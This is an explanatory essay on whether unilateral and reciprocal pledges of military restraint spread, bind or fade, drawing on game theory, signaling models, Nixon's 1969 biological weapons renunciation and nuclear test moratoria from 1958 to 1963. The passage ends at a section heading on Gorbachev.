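# Unilateral and reciprocal pledges of military restraint: whether they spread, bind or fade

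## What a declaratory pledge is

A declaratory pledge is a public statement by a government that it will refrain from a military act, made without a treaty. On April 18, 2022, for example, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, in which a missile fired from land, sea or air destroys a satellite in orbit and leaves debris. The pledge, published in the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), has no conditions, and Harris asked other governments to make the same commitment. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs'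 *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both contain this statement, in wording that differs by little more than a verb.

Neither promise went to a legislature for approval, and neither provided for inspections. The satellite promise is much easier for outsiders to check than the nuclear one, because other countries' radars can detect debris from a shattered satellite, while states closely guard how they would decide to launch nuclear weapons.

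### Treaties, codes and pledges

A president can make a declaratory pledge in an afternoon, and a successor can drop it without notifying anybody. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and after signing it each state must usually ratify it, which in the United States takes the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Arms control treaties also tend to require months of notice before withdrawal, and many entitle each side to inspect the other's bases or receive data on its forces. A declaratory pledge has none of these features unless the government chooses to add them.

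Two attractions of a declaratory pledge are speed and control over the wording. A government that drafts its own pledge can word it so that it doesn't restrict the programs the government wants to keep. Kimball (2022) recalled in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* that Washington had for years been wary of legally binding limits on anti-satellite weapons, in part because they might also restrict its missile defenses.

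A jointly drafted code of conduct falls between a treaty and a pledge. The best-known military example is the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, which states negotiated in 2002. It began with 93 subscribers, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Origins of the Code* (2022). Its founders chose a political instrument over a legal one partly because they wanted a result fairly quickly. Subscribers promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying missiles. They also file yearly declarations and give notice before launches, according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. But the Arms Control Association pointed out that the code is not legally binding and sets no formal consequences for a breach, and the research institute SIPRI notes that it has no mechanism for verifying subscribers' declarations.

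A code has no more legal force than a pledge, but its subscribers have all accepted the same text and attend the same regular meetings, so a breach is easier to identify. When governments pledge separately, each chooses its own wording, and two of them can appear to have made the same promise when they have not.

Confidence-building measures are easy to confuse with pledges. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as voluntary, non-binding measures that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. A state that sets up a hotline or sends a launch notice gives its rival information, while a state that makes a pledge gives up an option, at least on paper.

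### Kinds of pledge

The anti-satellite commitment was a unilateral pledge, which a state makes without waiting for other states to respond. It was also unconditional, since nothing in the text allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. A conditional pledge lasts only as long as a named rival also refrains. In 2019, for example, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed its own. The state that sets such a condition normally also judges whether the rival has met it, so it can abandon the pledge without admitting that it broke a promise.

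Reciprocal pledges are matching pledges by two or more states, made together or in answer to one another. The Lima statement is a pair of these, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made the statement before. Neither readout makes one government's promise conditional on the other's conduct. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, with or without an end date, that the state can lift. Governments have used the word for halts of every kind just described.

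Pledges also differ in what the state gives up, which largely determines how easily others can check compliance. Tests are the easiest to monitor. The Russian anti-satellite test of November 2021 created at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, according to Kimball, and the State Department said that many parties could verify the commitment the United States made five months later. Deployment pledges are harder to check because satellites can photograph launchers and bases but cannot always show which missile or warhead is inside.

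The main problem with pledges about the use of weapons is their exceptions. In its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice noted that nuclear-armed states had undertaken not to use these weapons in Latin America and the South Pacific, or against certain states without nuclear weapons. But the nuclear-armed states had reserved the right to use them there in certain circumstances, and the other parties to the regional treaties had not objected. An observer who sees no nuclear use in those regions cannot tell whether the pledge or ordinary caution prevented it.

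A pledge about how a decision is made is the hardest kind to check. The Lima statement concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. A state could break a promise about these by changing software or a procedure manual, and no foreign sensor would detect the change.

### What a General Assembly resolution adds

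Governments that want others to adopt a pledge often take it to the United Nations General Assembly. Each of the 193 member states has one vote there, and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Articles 10 and 11 of the United Nations Charter let the Assembly discuss disarmament and make recommendations about it. The Assembly can bind states only on the organization's own affairs, such as its budget.

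The UN General Assembly resolution that followed the American pledge, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), "calls upon all States to commit" not to conduct such tests. A state that votes for it recommends a pledge without making one. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* recorded 155 votes in favor, 9 against and 9 abstentions, but ten months later the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted only 37 national pledges. The Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (2022) took the preliminary committee vote as a sign of growing political support, which is about as much as a vote can establish by itself.

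Resolutions can gain legal weight more slowly through customary international law, the rules that arise when states follow a general practice and accept it as law. A resolution cannot create such a rule by itself, but it may be evidence of one or help one develop, according to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The same document exempts a state that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming. A state can record its objection in an explanation of vote, a statement of why its delegation voted as it did.

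In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered, among other issues, whether majorities in the UN General Assembly could by themselves create a customary ban on using nuclear weapons. Year after year, the Assembly had voted by large margins to ask states to conclude a convention banning any use of these weapons. The judges accepted that the votes showed what a very large part of the world wanted, but found no customary ban because the states that relied on nuclear deterrence had never accepted one. By the same reasoning, states without a weapon cannot bind the states that have it to a pledge of restraint just by outvoting them.

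### Spreading, binding and fading

A pledge spreads when other capability holders, meaning states that could carry out the act, also make it. A state that could not carry out the act gives up nothing by promising. According to Kimball, Russia, the United States, China and India have each shown that they can destroy a satellite. In the 2022 vote, Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so the United States was the only one of the four in the majority of 155.

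A state's capability is not always known. France welcomed the American announcement and said it had never carried out such a test, but a country with its missile industry could presumably develop the means. Its promise is worth less than India's would be, but much more than that of a state with no rockets. A long list of adherents might also make the next test more politically damaging, regardless of who is on the list. If so, the effect should be visible in what states with the capability do, which is a question about whether pledges bind.

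A pledge binds when a state would face consequences for breaking it, or when the state behaves differently because of it. Those consequences can be legal. Under principles adopted by the International Law Commission (2006), a public declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows a will to be bound, comes from someone with authority to commit the state, and is clear and specific. The state may not then revoke it arbitrarily. If its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. Under these principles, the American text of 2022, in which the United States "commits" not to test, is a better candidate for a binding pledge than the Lima sentence, in which two presidents affirmed a need. But Harris, as vice president, would have needed authorization, because only presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit a state by virtue of their office.

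Domestic politics can hold a pledge in place where international law does not. A legislature may write the pledge into statute or refuse to fund the activity, and a leader who reverses the pledge may have to answer to voters or party allies. Changed behavior is the most direct evidence that a pledge is holding, such as when officials cancel a scheduled test or rewrite a launch procedure.

A pledge can fade in several ways, some easier to see than others. A government that revokes a pledge generally announces it. A pledge with an end date lapses if nobody renews it. Less visibly, a government can keep a pledge but interpret it to cover less, or reissue it with an exception. Fading is hardest to see when officials stop repeating the pledge on occasions when they once would have, because no document records the change.

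Some later statements are hard to classify. Lonergan quotes the Chinese readout of a meeting between Xi and President Donald Trump in September 2026, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control." That sentence is broader than the one from Lima and does not mention nuclear weapons, so a reader could take it as a renewal or as a dilution. The American texts of 2022 and 2024 both remain on an archived copy of the Biden White House website, which is no longer updated. That is weak evidence of whether the pledges still hold, because a change of president leads to the archiving of every statement, whether it is kept or abandoned.

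### The problem of showing cause

If a government promises not to test a weapon and then goes twenty years without testing it, that may not show that the promise had any effect, because the government may never have intended to test. The same doubt applies to every case of declared restraint, and political scientists have studied it most closely in treaties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement and had inferred that enforcement matters little. They compared this to a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. The orchestras there may have switched to easier music. States also choose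 what they sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they avoid demanding agreements. Researchers therefore need to measure the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what the state would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

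They quantify the argument with a model in which two states start from tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. On this view, an agreement that survives without any threat of punishment is likely to be shallow.

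The arms control record gives the argument some support. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Cheating was common under agreements that demanded more, such as the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1920s, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The deep cuts at the end of the Cold War look like counterexamples, but Downs and colleagues were unsure how to count them because the Soviet behavior needed for comparison belonged to a political system that had since disappeared.

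Pledges are more open to this objection than treaties are, because a state chooses its own promise and no negotiating partner presses for more. The anti-satellite pledge fits the objection well. Kimball lists no American destruction of a satellite after 2008, fourteen years before the pledge, and the White House presented the commitment as protecting US interests in space.

Such promises may still affect what states do. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) argues that states may comply because the commitment compels them (constraint) or because of the conditions that led them to sign (screening). A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), sensibly points out that both can be true, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013) tried to separate the two by accounting for states' preferences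 about treaties, in effect comparing members with non-members that had been about equally inclined to join.

Comparisons of that sort need a large number of states, but only four countries have destroyed satellites and only nine have nuclear weapons, so the evidence has to come from within individual cases. Plans that predate the pledge are the most useful evidence usually available, because they show what the government would otherwise have done. Records of officials rejecting an option because of the pledge would be better still, but governments seldom release them. Without either, researchers can look for a change in circumstances. A pledge that required no sacrifice when it was made can later rule out something the government wants to do, such as testing a new weapon or responding to a rival that has resumed tests. If the state still refrains then, that is better evidence that the pledge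 constrains it than its restraint in earlier years.

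## Why a rival might answer restraint with restraint

A pledge can constrain the state that makes it without changing what its rival does. The rival's response depends largely on what it wants. Some governments would arm no matter what their neighbors did, because they hope to gain from being stronger. Others arm only because they fear being the one side that didn't, and they might welcome a chance to stop.

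### Two games

Game theorists model the difference with two simple games. In each, two states choose whether to arm or to restrain themselves, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The numbers represent how much a state values each outcome.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 3 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
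| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 points by arming instead of 2, and if the rival arms, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore arm and get 1 point each, though each would have gotten 2 if both had held back. A sincere pledge of restraint doesn't help in a single round, because a rival that believes the pledge still arms, to get 3 points instead of 2.

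The assurance game reverses the order of the two best outcomes, so a state prefers mutual restraint to arming alone, perhaps because weapons are expensive and it has no aggressive aims toward its neighbor. Each state does best by matching its rival, so either mutual restraint or mutual arming is stable once both states expect it. A one-sided pledge can lead to mutual restraint even in a single round, provided the rival believes it.

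Promises of restraint are hard to believe, even in the assurance game. A state that has already decided to arm gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it has a motive to promise restraint falsely, and the rival knows this.

### Repeated play

Rivals usually face each other more than once, which can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, describes two tournaments he ran in which computer programs submitted by game theorists and others played the game repeatedly against one another. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

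Suppose that after each round the two states play another with probability w. Against tit for tat, a state that always restrains itself scores 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). A state that always arms scores 3 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Constant restraint scores at least as much as constant arming when w is 1/2 or more, and above that level no other pattern of arming beats it.

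This result requires an open-ended future. If both states knew which round would be the last, both would arm in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so they would never cooperate. Each state also has to see what the other has done. After a false alarm, two states playing tit for tat can go on punishing each other for an offense that neither committed. With secret weapons programs, the opposite mistake is probably more common, where one side arms and goes unpunished because the other doesn't notice.

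A unilateral pledge resembles tit for tat's opening move, and a conditional pledge adds the threat to copy the rival. But strict reciprocity has a drawback, which *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows in a formal model. When a state reliably rewards restraint and punishes arming, even a hostile rival has a strong reason to cooperate, so the state learns little about the rival's intentions from its cooperation. A state that reciprocates less strictly learns more, but it gives up the short-term cooperation it could have had from hostile states.

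### Osgood's scheme

Under tit for tat, a side stops making concessions after one goes unreturned and resumes only when its rival makes one. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more patient strategy for rivals who deeply distrust each other, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, people in an escalating conflict form more stereotyped images of each other, judge more rigidly and find it harder to communicate. An isolated concession is then likely to look like a trick or a sign of weakness.

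Under Osgood's scheme, a state first announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. It describes each step before taking it and invites the rival to reciprocate, without insisting on a particular concession. It then carries out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, even if the rival has not yet responded. Each step is small enough that the state can still defend itself and retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position and then returns to conciliation. Advocates of the scheme often cite President John F. Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests.

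Psychologists tested these ideas in the laboratory, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. The players thought they were facing a person, but the opponent followed one of four programmed strategies. In the strategy modeled on Osgood's scheme, the opponent made a general statement of intent, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. In another, it made deceptive announcements, and a third was tit for tat.

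Svenn Lindskold also reviewed the wider experimental literature that year, in *Psychological Bulletin*, and found that it broadly supported Osgood. Players cooperated more when an opponent announced a cooperative move and then made it. Repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and conciliatory players who could retaliate had some protection against exploitation.

The evidence on retaliation is mixed. In one experiment, players could penalize a programmed opponent, which then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players cooperated more at first if the opponent had matched their penalties than if it had responded with larger or smaller ones. The difference faded, presumably because the opponent let players exploit its promises without responding. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse.

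These experiments show that announcing concessions and then making them can change how people play. They are weaker evidence about governments, which risk much more than points in a game. A laboratory player also learns the opponent's move at the end of each round, whereas a government may wait years to find out what a rival has built, if it ever does.

### A pledge as evidence

A government can rarely be sure whether its rival has assurance game or prisoner's dilemma preferences. We can assume that a trustworthy rival, meaning one with assurance preferences, will hold back, and that an untrustworthy rival, meaning one with prisoner's dilemma preferences, will arm. In this example, the government itself has assurance preferences and believes its rival is trustworthy with probability p.

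Suppose a state initially believes there is a probability p that its rival is trustworthy. If the state restrains itself, it gets 3 from a trustworthy rival and 0 from an untrustworthy one, for an average of 3p. If it arms, it gets 2 from a trustworthy rival and 1 from an untrustworthy one, for an average of 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least 1/2. If p is 0.4, restraint averages 1.2 and arming 1.4, so two states that would both prefer mutual restraint may end up arming.

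Suppose the rival now pledges to hold back, and that trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals would each make such a pledge 90 percent of the time. The chance that the rival is trustworthy and pledges is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is untrustworthy and pledges is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The probability that a pledging rival is trustworthy is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4, the same as before the pledge. Such a pledge is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and that an insincere state would make as readily as a sincere one.

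Suppose instead that an untrustworthy rival would make the pledge only 30 percent of the time. The chance that the rival is untrustworthy and pledges falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability that a pledging rival is trustworthy rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. Restraint is now worth 2 and arming about 1.67, so the state holds back. Silence also becomes informative, since the probability that a rival that does not pledge is trustworthy is only about 0.09.

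The pledge doesn't have to be a perfect test. If the state starts with a probability of 0.4, it is enough that an untrustworthy rival makes the pledge no more than 60 percent of the time. With the 90 and 30 percent figures, the pledge brings the state to the threshold only if the starting probability was at least 1/4. If it was lower, the state needs a stronger signal or some other reason to reconsider.

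A change of government can give a rival a reason to answer restraint with restraint. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary by the Stanford research center CISAC of a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, describes how leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible by making rivals less certain of their views of each other. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement, with intensive verification to limit the danger.

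### What makes a signal costly

An untrustworthy state will hesitate to pledge restraint only if the pledge is a costly signal, meaning an act or statement that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can send such a signal. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops. A president who promises on television not to test a weapon is tying hands, and one who scraps the weapon is sinking costs.

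A signal of restraint can require a large sacrifice and still not show that a state is trustworthy. In the worked example, a trustworthy state that wins its rival's trust moves from mutual arming to mutual restraint, a gain of 2 points. An untrustworthy state that wins the same trust moves from mutual arming to arming alone, also a gain of 2. Both types would therefore accept the same sacrifice to be believed, so a signal that requires an equal sacrifice from each cannot show the rival which type it faces.

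A pledge that ties a government's hands can give a rival reason to answer restraint with restraint, because the government is penalized only if it breaks its word. Suppose a government makes a conditional pledge and will lose 1.5 points at home if it arms while the rival is holding back. For an untrustworthy state, arming alone is now worth 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual restraint. The pledge has turned its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. This works only if the domestic audience would learn of the breach and could punish it, which is a lot to assume when the program is secret or the state is a dictatorship.

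Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found more generally that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above show why they might be. In a small preliminary contest with the same payoffs scaled down, an untrustworthy state would lose one point by holding back, whatever its rival did. A trustworthy state that sees a 0.4 chance of restraint in return would lose only 0.2 points on average, so it can take a step that an untrustworthy state would rather avoid.

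The step must then be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not imitate it to set up a bigger betrayal later, but small enough that a trustworthy state would dare to take it. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, expect competition even between states that mean each other no harm. Their critics reply that such states should always be able to find a step large enough to persuade the other side and still safe enough to take.

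Yoder and Haynes (2020) addressed this dispute in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* by testing Kydd's model on human players in the laboratory. They found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts, with a reservation about how often the players cooperated. Like the tests of Osgood's scheme, these experiments make the mechanism more plausible but don't establish that governments behave the same way.

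### Inspection that reveals too much

A rival's intentions would matter less if other states could simply watch what it does. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom arrange this, and they answer that monitoring tends to reveal more than compliance. In their model one state may try to arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming itself. A deal would spare both of them these costs. Without inspections, the monitoring state has to rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and a deal is possible only if

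δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, G is what the cheating state gains from its new weapons, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, because it forfeits the surplus if its effort succeeds and the weapons become known, or if the other state catches it first. The right side is the temptation to cheat. A deal without inspections therefore becomes harder when a weapon is easy to hide, quick to build or decisive in war.

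Inspectors raise τ. If that were their only effect, some deal would be possible in this model however strong the temptation. But inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If reliable detection requires more openness than that, no deal can satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed stocks of war material the Admiralty considered "dangerously low." The great powers did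 limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count without inspections.

A declaratory pledge does not expose a state's secrets to inspectors. But without inspections, a rival tempted to break the pledge should honor it only where other states can detect a breach by their own means.

States can ease the conflict between openness and security. Better sensors let them see more from outside, and open societies are easier to watch. A neutral inspectorate could report only on compliance, although the American penetration of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one. In the 1980s, American negotiators helped to rescue a treaty on intermediate-range missiles by proposing a sensor at a factory exit that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Daley (2026), writing about limits on AI in *Proving the Negative*, is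 less hopeful about technical remedies. Analysis that extracts more evidence of compliance from the same data can also extract more secrets, so the inspected state may respond by handing over less.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes a state that wants to arm because new weapons would win it better terms. If a state arms only out of fear, a rival's credible pledge can reduce its temptation to arm, and less monitoring may then be enough.

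### Waiting, and being exploited

Secrecy also affects when states agree to restraint. They mostly restrict weapons that at least one side already has, though it would seem easier to give up something nobody has built. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026), Canfil argues that this happens because states protect a technological lead by keeping their work secret. Secrecy stops others from copying the work, but it also hides how fast they are catching up. By the time the leading state finds out, the technology is usually emerging or in service. Early restraint appeals only to an unusually farsighted leading state that suspects its advantage won't last. Canfil supports the argument with case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

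Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the technological obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons are real but often overstated. It says militaries absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will stay in flux for years rather than months. It adds that some of the relevant standards and testing practices are already public because much of the technology is commercial. This is a fair answer to the worry that technology moves faster than diplomacy, but it only partly answers Canfil, since a leader can know how slowly their own forces adopt a technology and still not know how far a rival has progressed.

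The oldest objection to unilateral restraint is that a rival will exploit it. In both games, a state that holds back alone gets 0, when it could have had 1 by arming. Osgood's small steps limit the damage. If a step puts a tenth of the stakes at risk, a betrayed state loses 0.1 instead of 1. A government can also renounce something it can easily do without. Either precaution makes the pledge safer, but also easier for an insincere state to imitate, so the rival has less reason to believe it. The American renunciation of biological weapons is a good test of how this works in practice.

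### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defense. The decision did not depend on a Soviet response. In February 1970 the administration extended it to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

The United States was giving up a working arsenal, which in Fearon's terms was a large sunk cost. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the program had just come to fruition after 25 years. The Army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with agents including anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, and it kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*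 also lists two fungi for destroying wheat and rice crops, a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a test site in Utah.

The military sacrifice was smaller than the inventory suggests. A six-month review involving every relevant agency had concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The agents had a limited shelf life, so the stocks would have lost their value without replacement. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still deter a biological attack. Because it could tolerate a rival exploiting its restraint, the pledge was easy to give, but it was also weaker evidence that Washington would sacrifice something it needed.

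The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Nixon's decision removed an obstacle to the treaty, because the United States no longer had a program to protect. Britain had already proposed a draft convention, though, and Nixon endorsed its principles when he announced his decision.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly enlarged its program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

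In the terms of the worked example, the Soviet signature was cheap talk. The convention did not provide for inspections, so a government that meant to cheat could sign as easily as one that meant to comply. The signature therefore should not have changed anyone's estimate of Soviet intentions.

The reason the American example failed to persuade Moscow is less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet specialists did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their program better. On this account, the signal failed because Moscow could not verify that the United States had given up its program. But if Soviet leaders preferred to arm whatever the Americans did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, believing Nixon would only have made a secret program more attractive, since it would have given them a monopoly. The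 expansion of the Soviet program after 1972 fits either explanation.

Repeated play helped little because the United States could not reliably detect the violations it would have had to punish. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections was also hard to meet. Daley, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The convention still has no standing system of international inspection, which Daley also blames on disputes over biodefense and export controls.

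In the 1980s the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention but did not rebuild its own arsenal. American restraint evidently did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. That fits the 1969 review, which had found little military use for the weapons even before considering the Soviet response.

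## Nuclear test moratoria since 1958

A nuclear test shows whether a weapon design works. States have conducted more than 2,000 tests since 1945, and the United States conducted more than half of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Governments have tried four times to stop or limit testing by declaration. Their rivals have usually been able to check compliance by detecting radioactive debris and seismic waves.

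### The halt of 1958–1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. The pledge demanded little of the Soviets at the time, because they had just finished a long series of tests. The Americans were about to begin a series in the Pacific, and they went ahead with it.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect because aircraft can collect the debris that winds carry across borders. An American plane had picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949. Underground tests may release no debris, so monitors must rely on seismographs, which also record earthquakes. The experts concluded that about 170 land stations, with inspectors to visit doubtful sites, could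 police a ban on explosions down to 5 kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT.

President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to halt American tests for a year once treaty talks opened on October 31, unless the Soviet Union tested in the meantime. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November. Eisenhower said these had released the United States from its promise, but he kept to it.

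The pledges soon weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice before doing so. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Meanwhile the talks stalled over underground tests. American physicists had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling, would make its seismic signal much weaker. The three governments also had not agreed on what counted as a test. During the halt the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, which American officials did not regard as weapon tests.

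In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing that this would favor the Americans, and that Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests. Khrushchev was in the middle of a confrontation over Berlin, and his designers had new weapons to test. The Soviet Union announced its decision at the end of August and tested on September 1. One reason it gave was that France, a NATO member, had been testing, which shows how much latitude a state has when it decides for itself whether the condition on its pledge has been met.

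The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed its own tests, and atmospheric testing in April 1962. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says testing "resumed with alacrity." With about 178 explosions, 1962 became the busiest year on record. President John F. Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had used the test-ban talks as cover for its preparations. In March 1962 he said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

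### Kennedy's 1963 pledge and the partial ban

Fifteen months later, Kennedy offered a moratorium after all, but only on tests in the atmosphere, where air sampling made inspectors unnecessary. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, he declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He added that the declaration was no substitute for a treaty. Neither superpower had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since December 1962, so the pledge required no immediate change of plan.

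On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev proposed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished the text in ten days, and their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. France and China refused to join. Kennedy had pledged in a speech that June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and China broke that condition when it exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. By then the United States was bound by the treaty, which it could leave only on three months' notice, and it did not withdraw.

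Kennedy's speech may have led to the treaty. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that it set off a series of matching concessions, much as Osgood's scheme predicts. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to sending UN observers to Yemen, the United States stopped objecting to the status of Hungary's UN delegation, and the two countries agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by any president since Franklin Roosevelt.

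Kennedy's speech neither brought about the negotiations nor supplied the terms. He used it to announce that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Eisenhower had suggested a ban confined to the atmosphere in 1959, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain had presented a draft treaty covering the same three environments. The Soviet Union had rejected that draft because it left underground testing legal.

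The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement, but it wasn't enough by itself either. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year that December, the Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks were deadlocked for months. By July, Khrushchev had accepted a partial ban he had previously rejected. The speech may have helped to persuade him, and so may his quarrel with China, whose delegates were in Moscow for hostile talks that month. The most defensible reading is that the earlier negotiations supplied the text, the crisis provided a motive, and the speech perhaps led to an earlier agreement.

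The treaty also left the military with most of what it wanted. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that underground testing would continue vigorously and that the country would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. The two superpowers went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

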